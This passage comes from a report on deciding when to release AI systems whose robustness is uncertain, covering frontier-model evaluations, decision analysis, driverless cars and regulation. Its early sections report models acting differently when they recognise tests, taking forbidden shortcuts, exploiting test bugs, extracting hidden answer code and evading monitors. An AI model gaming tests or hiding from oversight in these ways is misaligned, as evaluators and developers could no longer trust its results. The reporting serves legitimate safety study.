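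Counting how often a model mentions tests in its reasoning is an unreliable measure of how often it recognises them. The trade publication Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a company that evaluates AI models, found such mentions in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 43% from a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may have recognised just as many but mentioned them less often.

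A more direct experiment is to change what the model is told and measure the effect on its behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the online forum LessWrong, reports one such experiment. Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt's first line identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task.

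Cheating can also spoil tests of what a model can do. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test, and on one task it extracted hidden code that gave the expected answer. METR found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and counted attempts to cheat.

One remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, replaced the last reply with one from the new model and labelled the results automatically. The news site Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's existing tests 99.72% of the time and that simulating real use lowered the rate sharply. It also reports that the simulation predicted most risks well but was off by a factor of ten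 or more for one, a form of cheating by GPT-5.4 known as "Calculator Hacking". Old conversations also can't include the new things people will try with a more capable model.

OpenAI has become more careful about what it concludes from such tests. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, it added that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### Three releases by Anthropic

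Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stronger protections than it had used for any earlier model, although it had not established that the model needed them. It had designed these protections, called AI Safety Level 3, for models that could substantially help someone with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Tests had ruled out this danger for earlier models but could not clearly do so for Opus 4. Anthropic added classifiers to block requests for help with such weapons and tightened its security against theft of the model. It thus treated an inconclusive test as a reason for more protection, which is sensible when the tests are weak and the possible harm is enormous.

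In April 2026 Anthropic went further and kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public, citing a leap in its ability to hack. It gave the model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Limiting access gave defenders a head start, which would have been useful even if Anthropic had overestimated the danger.

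On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards included a fallback that sent some requests to a weaker model. The decision to release it depended much more on those safeguards than on any finding that the model was harmless, and red-teaming can't prove that safeguards will hold. The safeguards also inconvenienced honest users. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), Anthropic updated its Fable and Mythos models in September after criticism of their cost, data sharing and readiness to refuse.

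OpenAI faced a similar choice that August, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). In September it concluded that Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold and decided to release the model broadly, while initially limiting the strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

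### What the release policies require

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model has High capability if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and Critical capability if it could open up unprecedented new ones. Before release, a High model needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. A Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI treated all three GPT-5.6 models as High for hacking and for biological and chemical risk. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for hacking and, for the first time in a model released to the public, High for AI self-improvement. Even a Critical rating therefore allows release if OpenAI judges that the safeguards meet the higher standard.

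Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models, whatever its competitors did. A new version in February 2026 dropped that promise and relies more on regular public risk reports. The 186-page report from August 2026 concluded that no pause was necessary if Anthropic followed the safeguards it described. Competition helps explain the change. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) describes executives who fear they will lose the lead if they hold back, and points out that when one company refuses on safety grounds, another is likely to step in.

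The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for dangers such as hacking and weapons. When a model reaches one of these levels, the company reviews a safety case before releasing the model to the public.

None of these versions sets a maximum failure rate like the one engineers use for aircraft. Current tests measure rare failures so poorly that a numerical limit might only give a false impression of precision. But without one, two committees could reach opposite decisions from the same evidence, and an outsider could not say that either had broken the rules.

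### Assessors inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested the finished model shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing*, Apollo Research (2026) argues that this is too late. Its main example is an incident in which unreleased AI models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so testing a final version could not have caught it. Evaluators also worked under restrictive terms. When METR published its findings on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text.

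Anthropic said on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to that of its own employees. The team's six members use company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can require some redactions but cannot veto METR's reports.

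In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the supporting evidence. Readers therefore learn what an independent group concluded, but must trust its judgement because they cannot check most of its reasons.

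OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Their assignments are narrower. Apollo Research says in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or on their successors. They will look for this in training, in tests and in OpenAI's own use of the models, and will also study whether a model's reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI has agreed to let them explain publicly what limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026) describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. This review is valuable because a company may not notice flaws in the tests it relies on.

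Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the scheme falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give outsiders the same access as employees. The criticism seems fair, because an assessor with a fixed assignment can miss a problem just outside it.

### Doubts among the staff

On 24 November Axios published an account of internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI, based on more than two dozen sources. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The sources described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training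 new models. Some employees also feared that executives would put profit before safety.

The article does not estimate what share of employees hold these views, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the sources have seen tests that the public has not, and their concerns fit published findings about models that recognise tests and evade monitors. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow more security work.

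One option under discussion is for AI companies to stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only internally. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". In August the company described a model called Model 2 that it had no plans to release. Its staff were already using the model "heavily" for coding and other work, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but if the model behaves badly, the company's own systems are exposed first.

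## Weighing uncertain robustness against a gain in performance

Waymo and Anthropic each had to decide whether to release a system that performed well but might fail in ways their tests had missed. If they held it back, people would go on using something worse. Decision analysis compares such choices by multiplying the harm from each possible outcome by its probability. It can show how much doubt about robustness is tolerable and what further evidence would be worth, but not whether the network is robust.

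### The break-even chance of fragility

Suppose an organisation has an old system that errs in 5% of cases, whatever the conditions. A new network errs in only 2% of ordinary cases. About 4% of cases are unusual, perhaps because of fog or an unfamiliar scanner, and an error in one of these does ten times as much harm as an error in an ordinary case. The new network errs in 6% of unusual cases if it is robust and 80% if it is fragile. The developers don't know which is true, because their test data included almost no unusual cases.

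Counting an ordinary error as a cost of 1, the expected costs per case are:

- old system: 0.96 × 0.05 + 0.04 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.068
- new network, if robust: 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.06 × 10 = 0.0432
- new network, if fragile: 0.96 × 0.02 + 0.04 × 0.80 × 10 = 0.3392

If p is the chance that the network is fragile, deployment has the lower expected cost when

0.3392p + 0.0432(1 − p) < 0.068, so p < 0.0248 / 0.296 ≈ 8.4%.

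The limit is low because a fragile network would add 0.2712 to the cost of each case, about 11 times what a robust one would save. The developers can decide without knowing p exactly. They should deploy if every reasonable estimate of p lies between 1% and 5%, and they should not if every reasonable estimate is above 15%.

The limit depends heavily on the other numbers:

| Version of the example | Old system | New, if robust | New, if fragile | Highest tolerable chance of fragility |
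|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.068 | 0.0432 | 0.3392 | 8.4% |
| All errors cost the same | 0.05 | 0.0216 | 0.0512 | 96% |
| Unusual conditions in 20% of cases | 0.14 | 0.136 | 1.616 | 0.3% |

When all errors are equally harmful, even a fragile network is only slightly worse than the old system, because it makes far fewer mistakes in ordinary conditions. Anyone who compares two systems by their overall error rates implicitly treats all errors as equally harmful. If attackers seek out unusual conditions, these might make up 20% of cases. A robust network is then barely better than the old system, so almost any doubt about its robustness rules out deployment. The choice between an adversarially trained image classifier and a more accurate ordinary one also depends on how often somebody will attack it.

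Safety engineers face a similar calculation when a system's claimed failure rate is tiny. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, consider a claim that a system fails at most once in a billion uses. Suppose the assessors are 99% confident in the claim, and sure that the rate is no worse than one in 1,000 if the claim is wrong. The chance of failure on the next use is then at most

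0.99 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.01 × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is 10,000 times the claimed rate. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% doubt. A claim of one failure in a trillion uses would leave the result almost unchanged, while raising confidence from 99% to 99.9% would cut it tenfold.

### What a test is worth

Suppose the developers in the worked example estimate a 20% chance that the new network is fragile, perhaps because one in five of their earlier networks turned out fragile. That is above the limit, so they should keep the old system unless they learn more. They consider a test that every robust network passes.

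Out of 1,000 such networks, 200 would be fragile and 800 robust. If the test catches half of the fragile ones, the other 100 pass along with the 800 robust ones, so a network that passes still has an 11% chance of being fragile. Because this is above 8.4%, the developers should keep the old system whatever the result, so the test is of no use to them even though it provides evidence.

If the test instead catches 80% of fragile networks, only 40 of them pass, and the chance of fragility after a pass is 40/840, or 4.8%. Now a pass justifies deployment. The expected loss per case, averaged over passes and failures, drops from 0.068 to 0.059, which is equivalent to avoiding about 9,000 ordinary errors over a million cases. A perfect test would avoid the equivalent of about 20,000. A pass starts to justify deployment when the test catches about 63% of fragile networks.

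Two tests that each catch half of fragile networks could also be enough. If the second test catches half of the fragile networks that pass the first, only 50 fragile ones pass both, and the chance that a network passing both is fragile falls to 5.9%. But if both tests rely on the same kind of attack, the second may catch nothing new. Developers can estimate a test's detection rate by running it on networks they have deliberately made fragile, although networks with natural flaws may be harder to catch.

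Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, examine whether a test score is enough to settle a decision. It isn't if two candidates can have the same score but call for different actions, as a robust and a fragile network do here. In a small check on eight image classifiers, they looked at each network's answer for a clean image, whether it was correct, and the network's confidence. In a median of 22.7% of cases, this information wasn't enough to tell whether the answer would hold if the image were corrupted.

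They also calculated the value of a further measurement, using two scientific databases. In JARVIS, a collection of data on materials, they used predictions of one property to decide whether a material passed a threshold on another. These decisions were wrong 20.3% of the time. Measuring the second property directly in every unclear case, about 97.5% of them, reduced the errors to 0.13%. Each measurement avoided about 0.207 errors on average, so measuring is worthwhile if it costs less than 20.7% of what an error costs. In Tox21, a database of chemical toxicity tests, only 1.19% of decisions were wrong before any further measurement, and the break-even cost of a measurement was 1.18% of the cost of an error.

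### Handing difficult cases to a fallback

The developers can also keep the old system as a fallback. Suppose a monitor recognises half of the unusual cases and sends them to the old system. The expected loss of the combination is 0.0412 if the new network is robust and 0.1892 if it is fragile. This raises the highest tolerable chance of fragility from 8.4% to about 18%. The test that caught half of fragile networks is now useful, because a network that passes it has an 11% chance of being fragile, which is below the new limit.

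False alarms matter little in this example. If the monitor also sends 10% of ordinary cases to the old system, the limit falls only to about 16%. False alarms would matter more if each one required the patient to travel to a specialist, as it did in Thailand.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version of this design for self-driving cars, with a "doer" that drives, a "checker" that monitors it and a fallback. The checker is often another network or the new network's own confidence. When the checker is the network's own confidence, the network abstains (gives no answer) if that confidence is low.

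Abstention works only if the network is less confident when it is wrong. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, shows why good calibration is not enough. A network that reports 95% confidence in every answer and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence does not show which answers to hand over. One method Rabanser proposes compares the network's answer with those of earlier versions saved during training, and abstains if they disagree. Rabanser also shows that someone can manipulate a network's uncertainty to hide its errors, or to deny service while its accuracy stays high. For example, a dishonest lender could make a network seem unsure about applicants it wanted to turn away.

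A fragile network may also be confidently wrong, as KataGo was when it estimated its chance of winning at above 99% shortly before losing. Suppose the monitor catches half of the unusual cases if the network is robust but only a tenth if it is fragile. Developers can then tolerate only a 10% chance that the network is fragile, so the fallback has added little. They need to test the fallback on cases where the network fails, as well as measure how often it activates.

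### Estimating risk by situation

An overall score does not give the separate error rates that these calculations need. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) proposes dividing the permitted operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night, and estimating the network's performance in each. New results from testing or live use update only the estimates for situations they may have come from. Weighting each estimate by how often its situation occurs then gives an overall figure.

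One evaluation tested a network that finds objects in photographs taken from cars. The network found 16,101 of the 24,650 people in the test images, or 65%. It found 65% in clear daylight and 58% on rainy nights, but only 5 of 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk. Finding all 22 would have raised the overall figure by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Because there are so few cases, CUBICS adds one success and one failure to the observed 5 out of 22, which gives an estimate of (5 + 1)/(22 + 2), or 25%. The same rule gives one third for trucks on foggy nights, where the system missed the only truck in the data. CUBICS also calculates how uncertain each estimate is. Herd and colleagues say that the result for fog would justify either keeping the system out of such conditions or collecting more data there. Restricting it seems right in the meantime, because even an optimistic estimate from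 5 out of 22 puts the true rate below about 45%.

That reading treats the 22 people as independent cases, although several may have appeared in the same photograph. CUBICS also counts missing a distant pedestrian the same as missing one directly in front of the car. Defining the situations in more detail would help, but their number grows quickly. Ten conditions with three possible values each produce 59,049 combinations, most of which would have little or no data. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the overall estimate also leaves out any situation that nobody listed.

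### Rules for when no probability is credible

The 20% chance of fragility was a guess based on earlier networks. For a new kind of network that nobody has attacked before, the developers may be unable to defend any estimate. Several decision rules are meant to work without one.

| Rule | Worked example | If all errors cost the same |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected cost | Deploy if the chance of fragility is below 8.4% | Deploy if it is below 96% |
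| Best worst case | Keep the old system | Keep the old system |
| Minimax regret | Keep the old system | Deploy |
| 95% confidence of being at least as safe overall | Deploy if the chance of fragility is below 5% | Deploy if it is below 5% |

The worst-case rule picks the option with the smallest worst-case loss. In the worked example, it keeps the old system, whose worst-case loss is 0.068, compared with 0.3392 for the new network. The rule is sensible when failure would be catastrophic, but it ignores how much the new network might reduce the loss. If all errors are equally bad, it still rejects the network to avoid a possible increase in loss of 0.0012 per case, and gives up a possible reduction of 0.0284.

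Minimax regret takes such savings into account. Regret is the difference between the cost of a choice and the cost of the best choice given the facts. Keeping the old system has a regret of 0.0248 if the network is robust, while deploying has a regret of 0.2712 if the network is fragile. The rule is to pick the choice with the smaller maximum regret, which here is keeping the old system. With only two options and two possibilities, this always gives the same answer as assuming that the network is equally likely to be robust or fragile, so it doesn't really avoid probabilities, and 50% may be a poor guess.

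British regulators often require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Developers must keep adding safeguards until the next one would cost too much for the risk it removes. They can sometimes apply this rule without knowing p. For example, the fallback that catches half of the unusual cases lowers the cost whether the network is robust or fragile, so they should add it if it is cheap. But ALARP by itself doesn't settle whether to deploy the improved system, which would still cost 0.1892 per case if the network is fragile. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that regulators who use ALARP in practice focus on whether a particular danger could have been reduced further, rather than on the overall rate of harm.

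The rule that a new system must be at least as safe as what it replaces can be interpreted in several ways. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted a form of it in 2017, and engineers call it a positive risk balance. If "safe" means lower expected harm, applying the rule still requires a probability that the network is fragile. If it means 95% confidence of lower harm, the chance of fragility must be below 5%, regardless of the stakes. If the rule applies to each situation separately, the new network fails even if it is robust, because it errs in 6% of unusual cases and the old system errs in 5%.

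Comparing a new network with the old system can also be unfair. Koopman and Widen imagine an automated car with 10% fewer deaths than the average car, entirely because of its automatic emergency brakes. A human driver with the same brakes would be safer still. The best alternative to a new network may therefore be an improved version of the old system.

The break-even figure is useful even when nobody can defend a probability, because people can check whether their disagreement affects the decision. If they disagree about whether the chance of fragility is 2% or 6%, and both are below break-even, they can still agree to deploy. If their estimates run from 2% to 40%, with break-even in between, the developers need a better test, a better fallback or a smaller release.

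### The argument for deploying early

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND argued in *The Enemy of Good* (2017) that waiting for nearly perfect driverless cars would cost lives. Their argument has five premises:

1. Human drivers cause a great many deaths. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016.
2. Driverless cars will already be somewhat safer than the average driver when they go on sale, perhaps by 10%.
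3. The cars improve by driving, so they will improve faster in wide use than in small test fleets.
4. People take decades to switch to a new kind of car, so a later start postpones most of the benefit.
5. The right measure is the total number of deaths, whoever dies and whenever it happens.

RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves examined. In one, cars that are 10% safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035 and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early release saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in the short term in most of them. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and said that he had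 no influence on the report.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the second premise treats the cars' safety as known. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, object that their safety will be highly uncertain at release. Kalra also acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. The smaller the expected improvement, the more confident developers must be for release to reduce expected deaths. Suppose a car is 10% safer than a human driver if its developers are right and twice as dangerous if they are wrong. Releasing it reduces expected deaths in the short term only if the chance that they are wrong is below about 9%. For a car that would be 90% safer if they are right, the limit is 47%.

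The third premise now looks doubtful as well. *The Enemy of Good* calls rapid improvement without widespread deployment implausible. Yet Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark over 271 million miles, less than 0.01% of what Americans drive in a year. That is too few miles to establish the death rate, but the record suggests that a small fleet can improve a great deal, so regulators do not have to choose between widespread deployment and waiting indefinitely.

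### Objections to early release

One objection is that every copy of a network has the same faults. If 10,000 cars each have a one-in-10,000 chance of a serious crash on a given day, and the crashes are independent, there will be about one crash a day. If the cars instead share a fault that a rare event triggers once in 10,000 days, the average is the same, but all 10,000 crashes happen together and hospitals could not cope. Koopman and Widen mention faulty updates, power cuts that disable traffic lights and overloaded phone networks as possible triggers. Staged deployment limits the damage from a faulty update because few cars have the new version at first. It offers less protection against a power cut that comes after the whole fleet has the new version.

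Some harm also cannot be undone. A company can withdraw a car's software, but it can't bring back someone the car has killed, or recall a chatbot's weights after the public has downloaded them. Waiting usually keeps the option of releasing later, which is a reason to wait if better evidence is on its way. A simple comparison of expected losses leaves this reason out. Releasing a system in stages reduces the number of irreversible failures but not the harm each one does. That is enough for a fault that causes minor collisions, but not if one misuse of a chatbot could kill thousands of people, so Anthropic's choice of who could use Claude Mythos Preview mattered as well as how many.

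Early release can also endanger people who gain nothing from it. If driverless cars saved 1,000 passengers but killed 100 more pedestrians, they would save a net 900 lives, but the pedestrians could reasonably object. A European Commission report in 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than before. The same problem arises over time, because today's road users bear risks that make the cars safer for later ones. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, recognise this as a choice for policymakers. Releasing the cars in stages does not solve the problem and can make it worse, since the residents of the first city face the least tested version. Setting separate risk limits for each group, or choosing first users who also benefit, would address it more directly.

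A bad crash could also turn the public against driverless cars. Kalra said that a backlash might halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life, so the right time for release was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". In a study that Koopman and Widen cite, people found driverless cars tolerable if they were four or five times as safe as human drivers, but broadly acceptable only if they were about 100 times as safe.

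By RAND's figures, though, the chance of a backlash would have to be large to justify waiting until 2040. Even if a backlash ended driverless cars for good, so that they saved no lives, early release would save more lives on average than waiting unless the chance of a backlash was above about 47%. Releasing in stages helps to preserve trust only if the company reports problems openly and stops when it should. Koopman and Wagner also warn developers against setting low standards at release in the expectation that later updates will fix the bugs.

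### How fast to expand a release

Koopman and Wagner argue that only deployment can resolve doubts about a driverless car's safety, but those doubts make deployment hard to justify. They imagine a developer who has recorded 100 million miles of driving. A dangerous event that occurs on average once in 100 million miles has a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings. If there are 100 kinds of such event, about 37 will be missing, and a car will meet one of those about every 2.7 million miles. They propose releasing the car on a reasonable expectation of safety, backed by testing and good engineering, and then watching for near misses, which are more common than crashes and can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

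In the worked example, a small release would quickly show whether the network is robust. About 40 of the first 1,000 cases would be unusual. A robust network would get two or three of those wrong, and a fragile one about 32. With a 20% chance of fragility, using the network for these 1,000 cases would cost about 34 more on average than using the old system. If the organisation then kept a robust network and withdrew a fragile one, it would save about 20,000 on average over the next million cases. But this works only if errors are discovered soon and the unusual conditions occur during the trial. A summer release would not test the network in winter fog, and attackers may wait until a network is widely used.

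Rare accidents give much slower feedback, so the developer has to decide how much further use an accident-free record justifies. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate a "confidence horizon", the amount of further use for which the risk of an accident stays below an accepted limit. Each stretch of safe use extends the horizon. A growing fleet uses it up faster, so a developer can control the risk by slowing the fleet's growth.

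The result depends on the evidence from before release. With no idea of the failure rate, a clean first stage leaves only an even chance of a clean second one, as in Littlewood and Strigini's calculation. Suppose instead that good engineering makes the developers 90% confident that the system is practically free of dangerous faults. If x is the chance that a faulty system survives one stage, the chance of a clean second stage is

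(0.9 + 0.1x²) / (0.9 + 0.1x).

This is at least 97% for every x. It is lowest when x is about one half, because a much worse system would probably have failed already and a much better one is less dangerous. A clean record and good engineering therefore support each other.

Confidence gained at one stage does not fully carry over to different conditions. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a car that has driven 69 million miles in one city without a death, and assessors who are 80% confident that it will be at least as safe in a second city. To meet a very demanding safety target, the car could still need much more testing in the second city, because the miles driven in the first do little to rule out the 20% chance that it is less safe there. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) suggests basing this confidence on how often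 dangerous situations occur in each setting, for example by comparing winter with summer on the same roads.

After a failure, developers usually fix the fault and start counting successful uses again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a more cautious rule from 1997, under which developers keep the whole record, including the failure, and assume that the fix changed nothing. Suppose all failure rates seem equally likely at first, and the developers want a 99% chance that the next use succeeds. They need 98 uses without a failure, or 198 uses in total if one of them failed. If the tenth use fails, they need 98 more successful uses if they start again, or 188 under the cautious rule. The rule is too harsh when a fix clearly works, but developers can misjudge a fix. Waymo's cars, for example, kept passing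 stopped school buses after a fix that the company had considered sufficient.

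## Laws, standards and procedures for deciding on release

A developer who has weighed the expected losses may still not be free to decide on release. Medical devices and aircraft need a regulator's approval before use, while the makers of most other AI systems decide on release themselves. The table compares five sets of rules: the European Union's AI Act, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rules for AI medical devices, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) guidance on machine learning, UL 4600 (an American safety standard for driverless vehicles), and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework. UL 4600 and the NIST framework are voluntary.

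| Rules | Who decides on release | Evidence of robustness | Numerical limit | If evidence is missing | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (high-risk systems) | Usually the developer; an outside body for some uses | Tests against thresholds fixed beforehand | The developer chooses it | The developer may not lawfully sell the system | The developer monitors performance and reports serious incidents |
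| FDA | The FDA | Test or trial data for the stated use | Varies by device | The FDA asks for more, narrows the use or refuses | The maker reports deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions |
| EASA | The regulator | Stability analysis and tests in adverse conditions | Set for aircraft functions, by severity of failure | The regulator withholds approval or limits the network's role | Makers and operators report failures and defects |
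| UL 4600 | The company, after an independent assessment | A safety case | None | The company must justify the gap | The company tracks whether the safety case's assumptions hold |
| NIST framework | The organisation | Measurements the organisation selects | None | The organisation records what it could not measure | The organisation follows its own monitoring plan |

### The European robustness duty

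The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, education and border control, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 15 requires these systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. The article uses robustness to mean resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which developers may achieve partly with backup systems. Resistance to adversarial examples, a large part of what researchers mean by robustness, comes under cybersecurity instead. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) try to connect the legal terms with the technical ones.

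A developer must use Article 9, on risk management, to work out what level is appropriate. It requires the developer to identify foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, reduce them as far as technically feasible, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This resembles the British rule that risks be as low as reasonably practicable, but Article 9 does not explicitly call for weighing cost. The developer must also test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that it has fixed beforehand.

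So the Act requires numbers but lets the developer choose them. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applications. It could allow a change of layout to alter an application's rank in at most 5% of cases, test this on 2,000 applications and declare that the software complies. A competitor could choose 20%. For most stand-alone systems, no outsider checks the declaration before the product goes on sale.

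The Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were originally due to apply to stand-alone systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until standards and other support were available, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The final amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 and sets fixed dates instead. These are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on how companies can combine the Act's risk management with similar duties under other laws, according to a timeline by FPF (2026), a privacy-policy group.

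Article 15 mostly does not apply to aircraft and cars, because the Act leaves them to their own safety laws. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the new regulation also amends the law on aviation safety.

### The standard that does not exist yet

European standards could define "appropriate" more precisely. Once the European Commission has approved a standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, regulators must presume that a system built to it complies with the law unless they can prove otherwise. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten subjects on which it has requested standards, with accuracy and robustness as separate items.

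CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, first planned a single document on accuracy and robustness, numbered prEN 18229-2. In December 2025 they expected to open it for public comment on 11 February 2026, but in February the draft was only about to go to the Commission for a preliminary check, according to ETUC's newsletter that month. By July the number belonged to a standard on transparency, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists accuracy as Part 4 of the series. *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, lists robustness as Part 5, with a starting date of 4 August 2026.

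The renumbering can easily mislead a developer. DIN still lists Part 2 with "Accuracy and robustness" in the title but an abstract about transparency. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, also points readers to prEN 18229-2 in its guide to the robustness duty.

Work on Part 5 began just under 16 months before the first legal deadline, which is tight but possible. To work faster, CEN and CENELEC adopted what their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls an "exceptional and temporary measure". Their draft on quality management drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough votes in January 2026, but they had published the final standard by July.

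Faster work will not by itself make the standard specific enough. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a claim of robustness means little until someone states which aspect of performance must stay stable, which changes it must withstand and where the system will operate. The planned standards cover all sectors, so they do not provide tests suited to particular uses. The paper proposes adding more specific layers beneath the general standard. This seems right, since blurred retinal photographs and job applications with unusual layouts call for different tests.

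### What ISO/IEC 24029 asks of an assessor

An assessor can use ISO/IEC 24029, an international series on the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is an overview with no binding requirements. It describes a process in which the assessor states a robustness goal, plans a test, runs it, analyses the results and decides whether the network has met the goal. If it hasn't, the developer changes the network or the goal, and the assessor starts again. The methods fall into three groups: statistical tests on data, formal proofs, and empirical methods such as field trials and expert judgement.

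Part 2, from 2023, covers proofs. Its scope, as Genorma's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* gives it, is how to select, apply and manage formal methods. The assessor chooses a property, defines the region of inputs in which it must hold, and picks a method that can handle the network. Part 2 describes several properties:

- Stability is the local robustness already defined for image classifiers.
- Sensitivity is how much the output varies when the inputs change.
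- Relevance concerns which inputs affect the output most.
- Reachability concerns what happens over several steps, as in the tests of VerticalCAS.

A third part, on statistical methods, was in its final ballot until 27 April 2026. The ISO/IEC draft recommends these methods because they can explore a wide range of inputs and supplement any other kind of assessment.

Parts 1 and 2 set no pass mark. Two competent assessors could follow them, choose different regions, and reach opposite verdicts on the same network. Both assessors would have to record what they tested, so a reader could at least see why they disagreed.

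### Medical devices in the United States

The FDA decides whether an AI medical device may go on sale. Most makers use the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a device is at least as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. A new kind of device with moderate risk goes through De Novo review, and the riskiest devices need full approval, usually with clinical trials. A 510(k) comparison is a weak test of robustness if nobody tested the older device under difficult conditions either.

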